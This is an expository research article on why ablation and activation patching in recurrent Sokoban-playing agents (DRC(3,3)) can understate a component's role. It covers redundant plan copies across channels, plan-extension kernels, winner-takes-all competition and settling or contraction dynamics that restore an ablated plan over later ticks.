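# Redundancy and recovery across ticks as a confound when ablating recurrent planning agents

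## Recurrent planning agents and what an ablation is meant to show

A recurrent neural network carries a set of activations, its hidden state, from one round of computation to the next. Some recurrent networks that learn to play games seem to plan in that hidden state, forming a sequence of future moves there before making any of them. Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means removing part of the hidden state and seeing what the agent can no longer do. In a recurrent network, the results are harder to interpret than they look, because more rounds of computation usually run between the removal and the measurement, and those rounds can restore what the researcher removed.

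Suppose an agent is playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and one number in its hidden state represents a push to the right that it will make five moves later. A researcher sets this number to zero at one tick, meaning one pass through the network's recurrent layers, and then lets the network continue running. Five moves later, the agent still pushes the box to the right. It may have chosen the push without using the number, or it may have relied heavily on the number, which the network restored within a tick or two, long before the push. Observing only the push can't distinguish between these explanations.

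### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves one square at a time, and stepping into a box pushes it one square further if the square behind it is free. The level ends when every box is on a target. Because the player can't pull boxes, some pushes can't be undone. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the game's difficulty to these irreversible moves. They also cite the result that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for solving it.

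A push that makes a Sokoban level unsolvable can look harmless when the agent makes it. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) describes a level in which the agent first pushes one box a single square to the right. It then takes another box to its target, and by then a third box can no longer reach its own. When the same agent gets extra computation before its first move, it delivers the other box first and solves the level. The outcome depends on the order of the pushes, so the agent has to settle that order before it pushes anything.

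Most work on planning agents in Sokoban uses the Boxoban levels, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated by computer and released in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose outer ring is wall, leaving 8×8 squares for play. The "unfiltered" set has 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing, and there are smaller sets of medium and hard levels.

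To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small recurrent agent, wiped its hidden state before every move, and kept the newly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. Experiments that use this set are therefore weighted towards levels where carrying information from move to move helps, although the set will also include levels that were simply too hard for a small network.

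### The DRC(3,3) agent

Guez and colleagues trained their agents by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from reward alone, without an explicit model of the game's rules or a built-in search procedure. Their architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is written DRC(D, N), where D is the number of recurrent layers and N is the number of ticks per environment step. An environment step is one cycle of observing, computing and acting. Later researchers have mostly analysed the internals of DRC(3,3). The research organisation FAR.AI trained and published a copy with 1.29 million parameters, and the details below follow that copy where versions differ.

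One environment step runs like this:

1. The encoder, two convolutional layers with no nonlinearity between them, turns the image of the board into 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one value for each square.
2. The bottom recurrent layer updates its state. Its inputs are the encoded board, its own state from the previous tick, and the output of the top layer from the previous tick.
3. The middle layer does the same with the bottom layer's new output, and the top layer with the middle layer's. That makes one tick.
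4. All three layers run twice more, with the same weights and on the same encoded board.
5. The action head, a small fully connected network, takes the top layer's output after the last tick. It produces a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the reward still to come.

Because the top layer feeds back to the bottom one, nine layer updates happen in sequence before every move. The hidden state then carries over to the next environment step without being reset.

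Each recurrent layer is a ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with gates that regulate what it stores and what it passes on, and in a ConvLSTM the stored values form grids and the weights are convolutions, so that the new value at a square depends on a 3×3 neighbourhood of old ones. In simplified form, the update of layer *d* at tick *n* is

$$c_d^{\,n} = f_d^{\,n} \odot c_d^{\,n-1} + w_d^{\,n}$$

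$$h_d^{\,n} = o_d^{\,n} \odot \tanh\left(c_d^{\,n}\right)$$

Here *c* is the cell state, which the layer keeps internally, and *h* is the layer's output state, which other layers and the action head take as input. The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. The forget gate *f*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old cell state remains. The write term *w* is the new content (in the full equations, a product of two gates). The output gate *o* scales the layer's output.

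Each of *f*, *w* and *o* is a function of the encoded board *e*, the output *h* of the layer below at the current tick, and the layer's own *h* from the previous tick. The bottom layer uses the top layer's *h* from the previous tick in place of output from a layer below. The simplification leaves out a channel that marks the edge of the board and a pooled summary of the previous *h*. The network spreads this summary over all squares so that information can cross the board faster than 3×3 convolutions allow.

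Only *c* and *h* in each of the three layers carry over from one tick to the next. With 32 channels and 100 squares per grid, that comes to 19,200 numbers. The network recomputes the gates and the write term at every tick. The encoded board stays constant within an environment step and enters every layer at every tick, which is called input injection.

Zeroing one value of *h* in one layer therefore leaves much of the agent's information intact. The matching value of *c* remains, and the next *h* depends directly on it. The other two layers keep their states, and at the next tick the agent again receives the board from which it first derived its plan.

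### The behavioural case for planning

Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent could do what a planner should be able to do, without looking inside the network. A planner should handle layouts it has never seen, and DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels after a billion environment steps of training. A planner should also handle more boxes than it trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, the performance of DRC(3,3) dropped by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one tick.

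The test most relevant to ablation is whether a planner does better with more time to think. A thinking step is an environment step on which the agent computes but makes no move. For DRC(3,3), each thinking step adds three ticks. The board doesn't change, so any improvement has to come from further computation on what the network already has. Guez and colleagues inserted up to ten thinking steps at the start of each episode and tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. The solve rate rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM without the grid structure showed no such gain.

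Later papers usually report a 4.7% gain from extra thinking steps, but they disagree on how many steps produced it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to feeding the network the first observation ten times. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues made the original measurement when they replicated the experiment on 50,000 medium levels, using 0 to 16 thinking steps. Their agent solved 76.6% of the levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six, its best result, so the gain is 4.7 percentage points from six thinking steps, or eighteen extra ticks. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the plain-language account by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), says the success rate levelled off or fell slightly beyond six. The "ten" may come from Guez and colleagues, who used at most ten thinking steps.

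With 50,000 levels, a gap of that size is not sampling noise, but it combines gains and losses. With six thinking steps, the agent newly solved 6.87% of all levels, close to three in ten of those it had failed before, and failed another 2.23% that it had previously solved. The extra computation changes the plan, more often improving it than making it worse.

The agent also seems to walk in circles to get more ticks before it commits itself. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues noticed that it sometimes circles without touching a box, mostly within the first five moves, even though every move incurs a small penalty. Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

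All this evidence is behavioural, and Bush and colleagues object that such behaviour might also come from complex learned heuristics that involve no plan. They call an agent a planner only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The last condition is causal, so testing it requires changing the supposed plan and seeing how the agent then acts.

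### Ablation, patching and what each is taken to show

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many boards, which removes information specific to the current board but keeps the activation at a typical size. The choice can matter in the DRC, where the channels that mark planned moves, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, take negative values at obstacles. Zero is not obviously neutral there, because it lies between the values for "push here" and "blocked". Taufeeque and colleagues zero the stored values of whole groups of channels to find where the agent keeps its long-term plan, and replace individual gates with their averages to find which parts of the update equations the agent can do without.

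Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, the donor run. For example, two boards might differ only in a wall, so that the agent pushes a certain box up on one and right on the other. The researcher runs the network on the "up" board, copies some activations, and pastes them into the run on the "right" board.

Ablation and patching support different inferences. If performance drops after an ablation, researchers conclude that the component was necessary for the behaviour. If the agent in the patched run pushes the box up, they conclude that the patched activations were sufficient to produce the donor's behaviour. Both conclusions have limits. "Necessary" means necessary for the quantity measured, on the levels tested, and given how the rest of the network ran. An ablation can also hurt performance just by putting the network into a state that did not occur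 in training. Still, a large effect shows that the intervention affected the behaviour.

A small drop in performance after an ablation may not mean that the component is unnecessary, and a failed transfer may not mean that it is insufficient. Even in a network that runs each layer once, later layers may compensate for what an earlier one lost, though they cannot rewrite the earlier layer's output. The risk of misreading is greater in a recurrent network, which rewrites the component at every tick because the same weights that first wrote it run again.

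### The confound

Write $s^n$ for the whole hidden state at tick *n* and *F* for one tick of computation, so that $s^{n+1} = F(s^n, e)$. At tick *k* a researcher ablates one component, which turns $s^k$ into a disturbed state $\tilde{s}^k$. Both versions then run freely for *m* ticks, and the researcher compares a readout *y*, such as the probability of the planned push:

$$\Delta_m = y\left(s^{k+m}\right) - y\left(\tilde{s}^{k+m}\right)$$

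A value of $\Delta_m$ near zero is consistent with the component contributing nothing to the readout, but also with it contributing a lot and the agent recovering from its loss within *m* ticks. $\Delta_m$ correctly measures the effect of removing the component at tick *k* only, so it is a mistake to interpret it as the effect of removing the component at every tick.

The loss of a component can have no visible effect because of redundancy or self-repair. Redundancy means that several components, or the same component at several ticks, hold the same information, and any one of them may be enough. The DRC's cell state and output state are a likely example, since Taufeeque and colleagues remark that the two look very similar. Self-repair means that the intervention changes what the rest of the network computes, and this change compensates for the loss.

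The update equation shows the difference between redundancy and self-repair. In an invented example, one value of *c* is 1, the forget gate is 0.5, and the write term adds 0.5 at every tick, so the value holds steady. An ablation then sets the value to zero once. If the write term keeps adding 0.5, the value rises to 0.5 after one tick, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. This recovery is due to redundancy, because the write term draws on the board and other channels, which held the information all along, and nothing in the network reacts to the loss. If the gap in the plan instead causes the write term to jump to 1 at the next tick, the value recovers immediately. This is self-repair, because the network does something it would not have done in the undisturbed run.

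Redundancy and self-repair can occur in the same experiment, and a researcher can't distinguish them by solve rate alone. To expose redundancy, the researcher has to remove the other copies as well. Self-repair appears as a compensating difference between the ablated and normal runs in parts of the network that were not directly changed.

Planning itself gives a reason to expect recovery. Bush and colleagues decoded the plan from the agent's cell state at each of the 15 extra ticks that five thinking steps provide, and found that it matched the agent's later moves increasingly well. At the start of an episode the plan is mostly missing, and the ticks fill it in. The same computation can probably fill in one missing push. The more an agent relies on improving its plan from tick to tick, the less a null result from a single-tick ablation counts as evidence against the plan.

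An agent's room to recover from an ablation depends on when the ablation happens and what the researcher measures. If the researcher ablates the top layer's output at the last tick of an environment step, the action head receives the damaged value with no tick in between. The same ablation at the first tick leaves two ticks before the next move and seventeen before the push five moves ahead in the opening example. Measuring the solve rate leaves even more room for recovery, because it counts only whether the agent finishes the level. An agent that walks in circles to get more ticks when its plan is incomplete might well do the same after an ablation, and the detour would barely affect the solve rate.

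Patching has the same problem as ablation. If a researcher pastes the donor's plan into the hidden state at one tick, the network receives the unchanged board again at the next tick and may overwrite the pasted plan with one that fits the board. The agent then pushes to the right as before. The patched activations may well have been the agent's plan, but the researcher would conclude that they were not sufficient. Bush and colleagues steer a DRC agent by adding vectors to its cell state, and they reapply part of that intervention at every environment step.

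## How the Sokoban agent keeps and rebuilds its plan

Researchers understand much of how DRC(3,3) can restore a removed piece of its plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labelled most of the 96 channels in the agent's hidden state by hand. They also traced how the channels are connected by convolution kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. The work was published at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

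Their account implies four ways a plan can survive damage at one tick. Other channels hold copies of it, kernels rebuild it from the remaining pieces, competition between directions restores its strength, and the next observation shows the board again. All four are part of how the agent normally plans.

### Copies in several channels

A path channel stands for one or more directions of movement. In a channel for pushes to the right, a strong activation at a square means that a box on that square will go right. A route is a chain of neighbouring squares, each marking the move that leads to the next. The 96 channels fall into seven groups:

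| Group | What a strong activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A future push in one direction from this square | 20 |
| Agent movement | A future move of the agent in one direction from this square | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The same move, on all squares at once | 4 |
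| Entity | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Unclear | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. The plan for the boxes passes from the box-movement channels to the agent-movement channels, which add the walk from one box to the next. At the second tick of each environment step, four grid-next-action channels then pick out the next move. At the third tick, four pooled channels spread that move over the board, and the action head reads it. These eight channels hold only the next move, which the network recomputes at every step.

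Of the 20 box-movement channels, three mark pushes up, six down, five left and six right. Nine are in the bottom layer, seven in the middle and four in the top. Zeroing one channel therefore leaves two to five others for the same direction. Bush and colleagues found a similar spread across layers in a DRC agent they trained separately. Their linear probes, simple classifiers that predict future moves from activations, worked about equally well on all three layers.

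Erasing every copy of one push requires knowing each channel's offset and sign. Many channels store a square's value one square up or to the left, and of the six channels for pushes down, only two store it at the square itself. Channel 2 of the bottom layer (L0H2) marks a push down with a positive value, while channel 17 of the middle layer (L1H17) marks it with a negative one. A researcher who zeroed the same position in all six channels would miss some of the copies and damage the plan for neighbouring squares.

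The copies also cover different time ranges, with short-term channels marking pushes up to about 10 steps ahead and long-term channels marking pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the box-movement channels are long-term: three for down, two for right, and one each for up and left. The number of copies of a push can change as the push gets closer. One long-term channel for downward pushes fades once the short-term channels start to mark the same push, while the long-term channel for upward pushes stays active alongside the short-term ones.

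Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons why this redundancy is useful. First, separate time horizons let the agent plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later. Second, having channels in several layers makes the plan spread faster, because each layer can extend a path by one square, and a path that continues from layer to layer can grow by several squares within one environment step. Neither reason concerns protection against damage.

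Copies of the plan that exist for speed feed one another, so they are not independent backups. If part of the bottom layer's copy is missing, the input to the middle layer's copy is weaker within the same tick, and the damage can spread upwards before anything repairs it.

### Regrowing a path from the board

To see what input injection contributes to the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues combined the linear encoder's weights with the gates' weights into single 9×9 kernels that map the image directly to a gate. Some of these kernels mark squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction. Others mark squares from which a push in that direction would lead towards a target. The kernels supply the initial path segments at both the box and the target on every tick, even if the hidden state has lost them.

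These beginnings are short, so the board alone accounts for little of what a path channel holds. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted each channel's activations with a linear regression on the current board and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the fitted values had an average correlation of 66% with the real ones, but this fell to 21% when the regression used only the board. For entity channels, the figures were 77% and 71%. The next tick can probably restore an erased target marker directly from the board, whereas most of an erased path has to be built up again.

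Linear and turning plan-extension kernels extend a path. Linear kernels copy an activation to the next square in the same direction, both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Turning kernels pass it to a channel for another direction. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. The encoder and the entity channels subtract from the path channels at walls, boxes and targets, which keeps the path from continuing past them.

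A path grows more slowly than the architecture would allow. The nine layer updates in each environment step could in principle extend it by nine squares. On a 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw activations reach 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) counted the squares for which a probe decodes a planned push. On hard levels, this number grew by 2.03 per step while the agent walked in circles and by 1.37 at comparable moments when it didn't. These are measurements of different things, but both suggest that a long gap would take several steps to close.

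The extension kernels can also remove a path. When a growing path hits a wall, the path channel takes a value of the opposite sign there, and the kernels carry this value back along the path. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this prunes the last few steps and lets an alternative emerge. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides on the same work by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows an example in which the path has run into a wall at step 5 and has been corrected by step 9. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the path went straight through the wall.

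Ablating with a zero leaves a gap that the neighbouring squares can fill. Ablating with a value of the opposite sign resembles the network's own signal for a blocked square, so the kernels might spread that value and prune a good path. The second ablation could then look more damaging, even though both removed the same push.

### Competition between directions

Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, while channels for the same direction reinforce themselves and each other. The gates' sigmoid functions sharpen the difference between directions, so a direction that starts slightly ahead soon suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

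The researchers demonstrate this on a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. The encoder adds both routes, which are visible at tick 1 of step 0 (counting steps and ticks from zero). Four ticks later, at tick 2 of step 1, the network has settled on "down" at the box's square. The self-reinforcing weights for "down" are slightly stronger than those for "right", which is enough to break the tie. When the researchers removed the kernels between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

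After an ablation, winner-takes-all can help or hinder recovery. If the neighbouring squares have partly restored the planned direction at the ablated square and no other direction is active there, self-reinforcement should bring it back towards full strength. If a competing direction was only slightly weaker before the ablation, it may win before the planned one has recovered.

Long-term channels are not subject to this competition, so they can store a second push from the same square. Suppose one box will go right from a square now and another will go down from it later. The short-term channel for "right" suppresses one of the gates of L1H17, the short-term channel for "down", while a long-term channel, L0H14, already marks the later push. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the suppression ends, the gate opens, and L0H14 can activate L1H17.

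The effect of an ablation on such a square depends on its timing. Before the first push, zeroing L1H17 doesn't remove the second push, because that channel doesn't hold it yet. Just after the transfer, zeroing L1H17 removes a copy that L0H14 may still be able to supply again. Zeroing all the long-term channels for "down" before the first push could remove the only direct marks of the second push, and the agent could then restore it only from the combined path channels and the neighbouring squares.

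### The next observation

At the first tick after a move, the agent receives the updated board. Kernels that detect the agent and the boxes then contribute to the path channels with the opposite sign to a planned move, which deletes the move just made. Without this deletion, the plan would still contain pushes that the agent had finished.

The agent can also use the new board to rebuild missing parts of its plan. After a push, the box is one square further along its route, so the encoder starts the path from there and the remaining route is shorter. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent planning on levels where walls appear and disappear during play, so new observations can change the plan as well as restore it.

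During thinking steps, the encoder still supplies the beginnings of paths, but no box moves closer to the gap, so a damaged plan can recover only in the other three ways.

### One erased square, tick by tick

This case is a reconstruction from the published mechanism, not a reported experiment. A box stands at row 3, column 2, with the agent to its left. The only open route to the target goes two squares right, four down and two right. After the first tick of the first environment step, a researcher erases the third push down, at row 5, column 4, from the plan. The agent needs two moves to get round the box at the corner, so it makes this push on its seventh move, which leaves 20 ticks for recovery. The erased square is in line with neither the box nor the target, so the encoder kernels alone can't mark it again.

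Suppose first that the researcher zeroes only the output of L1H17 at that square:

- **Tick 2.** The bottom layer updates and still holds the push in L0H2, which feeds L1H17. When the middle layer updates, this copy restores most of the missing value. The middle layer's own cell state also survived, but it probably contributes less, since replacing the old cell state with its average at the start of every step lowers the agent's performance by only about 21%.
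- **Tick 3.** Self-reinforcement makes up any remaining difference. The action head then receives a plan close to the undisturbed one.

Now suppose that the researcher erases the push from all six channels for "down", in both the output state and the cell state, with the right offset for each:

- **Tick 2.** No direct copy is left, but the squares above and below still say "down". In the bottom layer, the forward kernel extends the path from row 4 and the backward kernel extends it from row 6, so both contribute to row 5. The middle layer then does the same with its own neighbouring squares and with the bottom layer's new value.
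- **Tick 3.** No other direction is active at the square, so the winner-takes-all kernels strengthen "down". The agent's next move is a push to the right on another square, and the action head would hardly register the gap even if it were still open.
- **Third environment step.** After two pushes to the right, the box is directly above the erased square. If the gap has somehow persisted, the encoder kernels can now mark the squares below the box, including this one. The agent makes the push four moves later.

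In the first version, the copy in the layer below refills the square. In the second, the extension kernels refill it, with the new observation as a fallback. The shape of the kernels doesn't determine how strong the refilled value is, so recovery in the second version might take one tick or several. The combined path and agent-movement channels also keep traces of the push, which could speed up that recovery.

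If the researcher erases all four downward pushes, the path has to regrow from both ends of the gap, and the weaker turning kernels have to restart it at the corners. At about two squares per step, this would take around two environment steps, well before the agent reaches the first erased push on its fifth move.

### What would not come back

Extension kernels can restore an erased push if the rest of the route determines it, but they can't restore a choice that the board leaves open. On the level with two equally good routes, erasing "down" only at the box's square would let the backward kernel restore it from the rest of the chosen route. If the researcher erased the whole route, both routes would start again from the encoder. The network might well choose "down" again, but only because its fixed weights favour it. If the first choice had depended on the network's state at the time, the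 second could differ.

Taufeeque and colleagues show that such choices depend on the hidden state. In two runs on the same level, they started the network with two unfinished paths to a target, a longer one on the left and a shorter one on the right. When both paths lacked two squares, the left one won because it arrived with a stronger activation. When the left path lacked three squares and the right one lacked two, the right path won.

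Steering experiments also suggest that the agent rebuilds its plan. In the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, adjusting activations could make the agent commit to one of two equally valued plans. But when the researchers stopped pushing it towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. They suggest that their method changed the plan only at the current square of the box or agent and left contradictory information on other squares. The extension kernels would use that leftover information to regrow the original path.

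The network may also lose the results of earlier search. In the wall example, the corrected path was in place four steps, or twelve ticks, after the collision. If an ablation erased both that path and the values that had pruned the bad one, the network might have to search the same dead end again. It would probably still find the corrected path, but much later than if it had lost only one square, and perhaps after the agent had made a bad push.

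Long plans depend on such history. On medium levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when the researchers limited the path channels to what the network could compute from the previous observation, starting from an empty hidden state. A plan rebuilt from the board in one environment step is therefore not a full substitute for one developed over many steps. Distance is also a limit, because activations on very large levels fade after about 10 to 15 squares unless researchers scale up the recurrent weights. This should seldom matter on the training levels, which are small.

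The published account doesn't predict the order in which the agent moves the boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when it switches. If an ablation disturbed this order, the agent might recover the path for each box but still make the level unsolvable by moving the boxes in the wrong order.

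### Other training runs and other networks

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structures in four more DRC(3,3) agents, trained from different random seeds. They labelled channels automatically by how well each predicted future moves, requiring an AUC above 0.95 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the main network, this method found 31 box-movement channels, while labelling by hand found 20, so the automatic counts are better for comparing networks than for determining the exact number of copies.

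| Network | Box movement | Agent movement | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 |
| Further seed 1 | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| Further seed 2 | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 |
| Further seed 3 | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Further seed 4 | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 |

All five networks have extension kernels that run forwards and backwards, and most show the expected winner-takes-all pattern. This is good evidence that the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. But redundancy varies among the networks. One has only two long-term channels by this count, so the same ablation could remove a larger share of its distant plan.

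The paper states that its evidence covers one architecture and one game. Its explanation of the main network is also incomplete. The unlabelled channels sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels, and moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change which plan the network selects for no obvious reason. The reconstruction above would not show a recovery that runs through these channels.

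Other agents seem to form plans too. Bush and colleagues report evidence from DRC agents with different numbers of ticks, a Sokoban agent without recurrence, and a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan of the one-layer, one-tick DRC(1,1) also improves during thinking steps, although the plan predicts distant pushes less well. These results come from behaviour and probes, so they don't show whether the same kernels would rebuild a damaged plan.

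A similar network can learn a different procedure. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short account of work at FAR.AI in 2023 that led to the Sokoban research, describes a recurrent convolutional network that solves mazes by elimination. It marks dead ends as negative and fills an intersection with a negative value if all the branches that reach it are negative. An erased square on the correct path might also recover in this network, but from the marks on the dead ends around it, so damage to those marks could matter more than damage to the path itself.

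## Why settling dynamics erase a disturbance

The Sokoban agent rebuilds its plan with extension kernels and spare copies, but a recurrent system can recover from damage without either if it settles, meaning that it approaches the same state from different starting points. How much of an ablation's effect remains at the readout then depends mainly on how fast the system settles and how many ticks have passed.

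### A single number that settles

Let the hidden state be a single number *h* and the input a constant *x*. Each tick computes

$$h^{n+1} = a\,h^n + (1-a)\,x$$

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. The tick keeps a fraction *a* of the old value and takes the rest from the input, so *h* approaches *x* from any starting value. Now run two copies and add δ to *h* in one of them. Both copies receive the same (1−*a*)*x*, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. After *m* ticks, the gap between them is $a^m\delta$.

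With *a* = 0.5, the gap halves at every tick. Suppose a researcher reads *h* after tick 9, which in DRC(3,3) would be the end of the third environment step. A disturbance made just after tick 1 goes through eight updates and shrinks to 0.4% of its original size, while one made just after tick 8 goes through one update and shrinks to 50%. The same component looks trivial in the first experiment and important in the second, even though the initial disturbance and the readout are the same size and type in both. With *a* = 0.9, the system settles more slowly, and 43% and 90% of the disturbances remain.

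This system has no second copy of *h* to fall back on. The lost value comes back from *x*, which enters at every tick.

In the DRC, the rate at which a disturbance fades depends on many weights together, and on the board. The forget gate scales the old cell state in the same way as *a*, but it does not set this rate alone. Taufeeque and colleagues found that replacing the forget gate with its average at the first tick of every step lowered performance by only 2.66%. Most of the information from the previous tick travels through the output state *h* and the convolution kernels that act on it.

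### Contraction

The same argument works for a whole network if every tick brings any two states closer together. Write *F* for one tick and keep the encoded board *e* fixed. *F* is a contraction if there is a number α below 1 such that, for every pair of states,

$$\lVert F(s,e) - F(\tilde{s},e)\rVert \le \alpha\,\lVert s-\tilde{s}\rVert$$

By the Banach fixed-point theorem (1922), such a map has exactly one fixed point, a state that the tick leaves unchanged, and repeated ticks converge to it from any starting state. There can't be two fixed points, because a tick would leave the distance between them unchanged, while a contraction has to shrink it.

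If the readout *y* changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the state, the effect of a single-tick ablation at tick *k*, measured *m* ticks later, has the bound

$$|\Delta_m| \le L\,\alpha^m\,\lVert s^k-\tilde{s}^k\rVert$$

This bound does not depend on what the ablated component does, so the effect of the ablation must vanish whether the component holds the agent's next push or nothing useful.

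Ordinary training doesn't guarantee contraction, but some researchers build it in. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, design recurrent models that are contracting for any choice of weights. Their definition covers inputs that change over time, as they do in a game. Two copies that start in states *a* and *b* and receive the same sequence of inputs must satisfy

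$$|x_t^a - x_t^b| \le K\alpha^t\,|a-b|$$

for some positive *K* and some α below 1. Such a model forgets its starting state exponentially. But *K* can be larger than 1, so the gap may grow before it shrinks.

A system of two numbers, *u* and *v*, can show this growth. Suppose *v* halves at every tick, and the new *u* is half the old *u* plus twice the old *v*. If a researcher adds 1 to *v* and reads *u*, the effect is 0 at first, then 2 after one tick, 2 after two, 1.5 after three and 1 after four. An immediate readout would therefore miss an effect that is twice the original disturbance one tick later. Damage to the bottom layer of the Sokoban agent could behave like this as it spreads to the layers above.

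In a game, an ablation can easily break the condition that both copies receive the same inputs. If it changes even one move, the two copies then receive different boards. A contracting network would recover its hidden state if the boards became the same again, but in Sokoban the disturbance may remain in the board permanently, because the agent can't pull a box out of a corner.

### Why the input has to come back at every tick

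Without *x*, the first equation becomes $h^{n+1} = a\,h^n$, and *h* goes to zero from every starting state. If the board entered such a network only once, as its starting state, the network would lose the board at the same rate as it loses a disturbance. Input injection avoids this by making the settled state depend on the board while the starting state fades.

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) added input injection, which feeds the puzzle in again at every iteration, to recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as mazes. Earlier networks of this kind often produced worse answers when they ran for many more iterations than in training. Bansal and colleagues argue that input injection lets a network reproduce features that have been lost or damaged.

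They also changed the training so that the network learns to improve partial solutions, including ones with errors in them. For each batch, the network first runs for a random number of iterations, and the state it reaches becomes a new starting point. It is then trained to reach the solution from there after another random number of iterations. This in effect trains the network to repair ablations, at least those that leave a state resembling a partial solution.

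Some transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly now use input injection. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) combines it with a random starting state to push the model towards a fixed point that depends on the input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, under its stability conditions, small changes in the starting state don't move the fixed point, although changes in the input still do.

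The DRC has the input injection that this kind of recovery requires, but that doesn't make it a contraction.

### Several attractors, cycles and lasting memory

A contraction has only one state to settle into for each input. A network that can commit to either of two routes on the same board needs more. The smallest example is

$$h^{n+1} = \tanh(2h^n)$$

It has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. The outer two are attractors, meaning that nearby states return to them. Zero is not, because a small deviation from it roughly doubles at each tick.

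If we push the state from 0.96 down to 0.1, its next values are 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95, and after seven ticks it is within 0.001 of its starting value. If we push it down to −0.1 instead, it goes through the same values with a minus sign. It then stays at −0.96, because the second push, though only slightly larger, took it past zero.

The speed of recovery also varies here. After the push to 0.1, the first tick closes about a tenth of the gap, and the sixth closes more than four fifths of what is left. A researcher who stopped after two ticks might conclude that the disturbance would last.

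Zero ablation puts this system's state exactly on the dividing line, where it stays because tanh(0) = 0. In a larger network, small contributions from other components would push it to one side or the other. Zero is not a neutral value in the DRC's path channels either, so if a square is zeroed, small biases in the weights could decide the winner-takes-all competition there.

A network can also settle into a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states. If the update has a minus sign, as in $h^{n+1} = -\tanh(2h^n)$, the state alternates between 0.96 and −0.96. After a push from 0.96 to 0.1, it returns to the cycle in step with the undisturbed run. After a push from 0.96 to −0.1, it returns to the same cycle but stays one tick out of step. In the second case, comparing the two runs tick by tick would show a large permanent gap, but a readout averaged over the cycle would show none.

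A state can also change within each tick without being in a limit cycle across ticks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) proves that when a repeated block of layers reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it does too. These fixed points can differ between layers, so the state follows the same path in every pass. Comparing states at the same layer in successive passes avoids mistaking this movement for a failure to settle.

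Some systems keep a disturbance at full size. If each tick adds the input to the old state, $h^{n+1} = h^n + x$, the gap between a disturbed copy and an undisturbed copy with the same input never changes. A network needs something close to this to remember information that is no longer in its input. In chaotic systems, small disturbances grow, and Lyapunov exponents measure their average growth rate.

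### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, introduced the term "path independent" for a computation that, for a given input, converges to the same limiting behaviour whatever its current state. One of their examples is $x_{t+1} = (x_t+1)/2$, which is the first system above with *a* = 0.5 and an input of 1. Their counterexample is $x_{t+1} = x_t+1$, whose value always depends on where it started and how long it has run.

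Path independence is a weaker condition than contraction. It allows the limiting behaviour to be a cycle and the gap between two runs to grow for a while, and it doesn't require the gap to shrink at any particular rate.

Anil and colleagues asked which networks can use extra computation to solve harder problems than those in training. They studied equilibrium models, which search for a fixed point of a learned update that takes both the current state and the input. Some of these models repeat the update, as a DRC does, and others use a numerical solver to find a fixed point.

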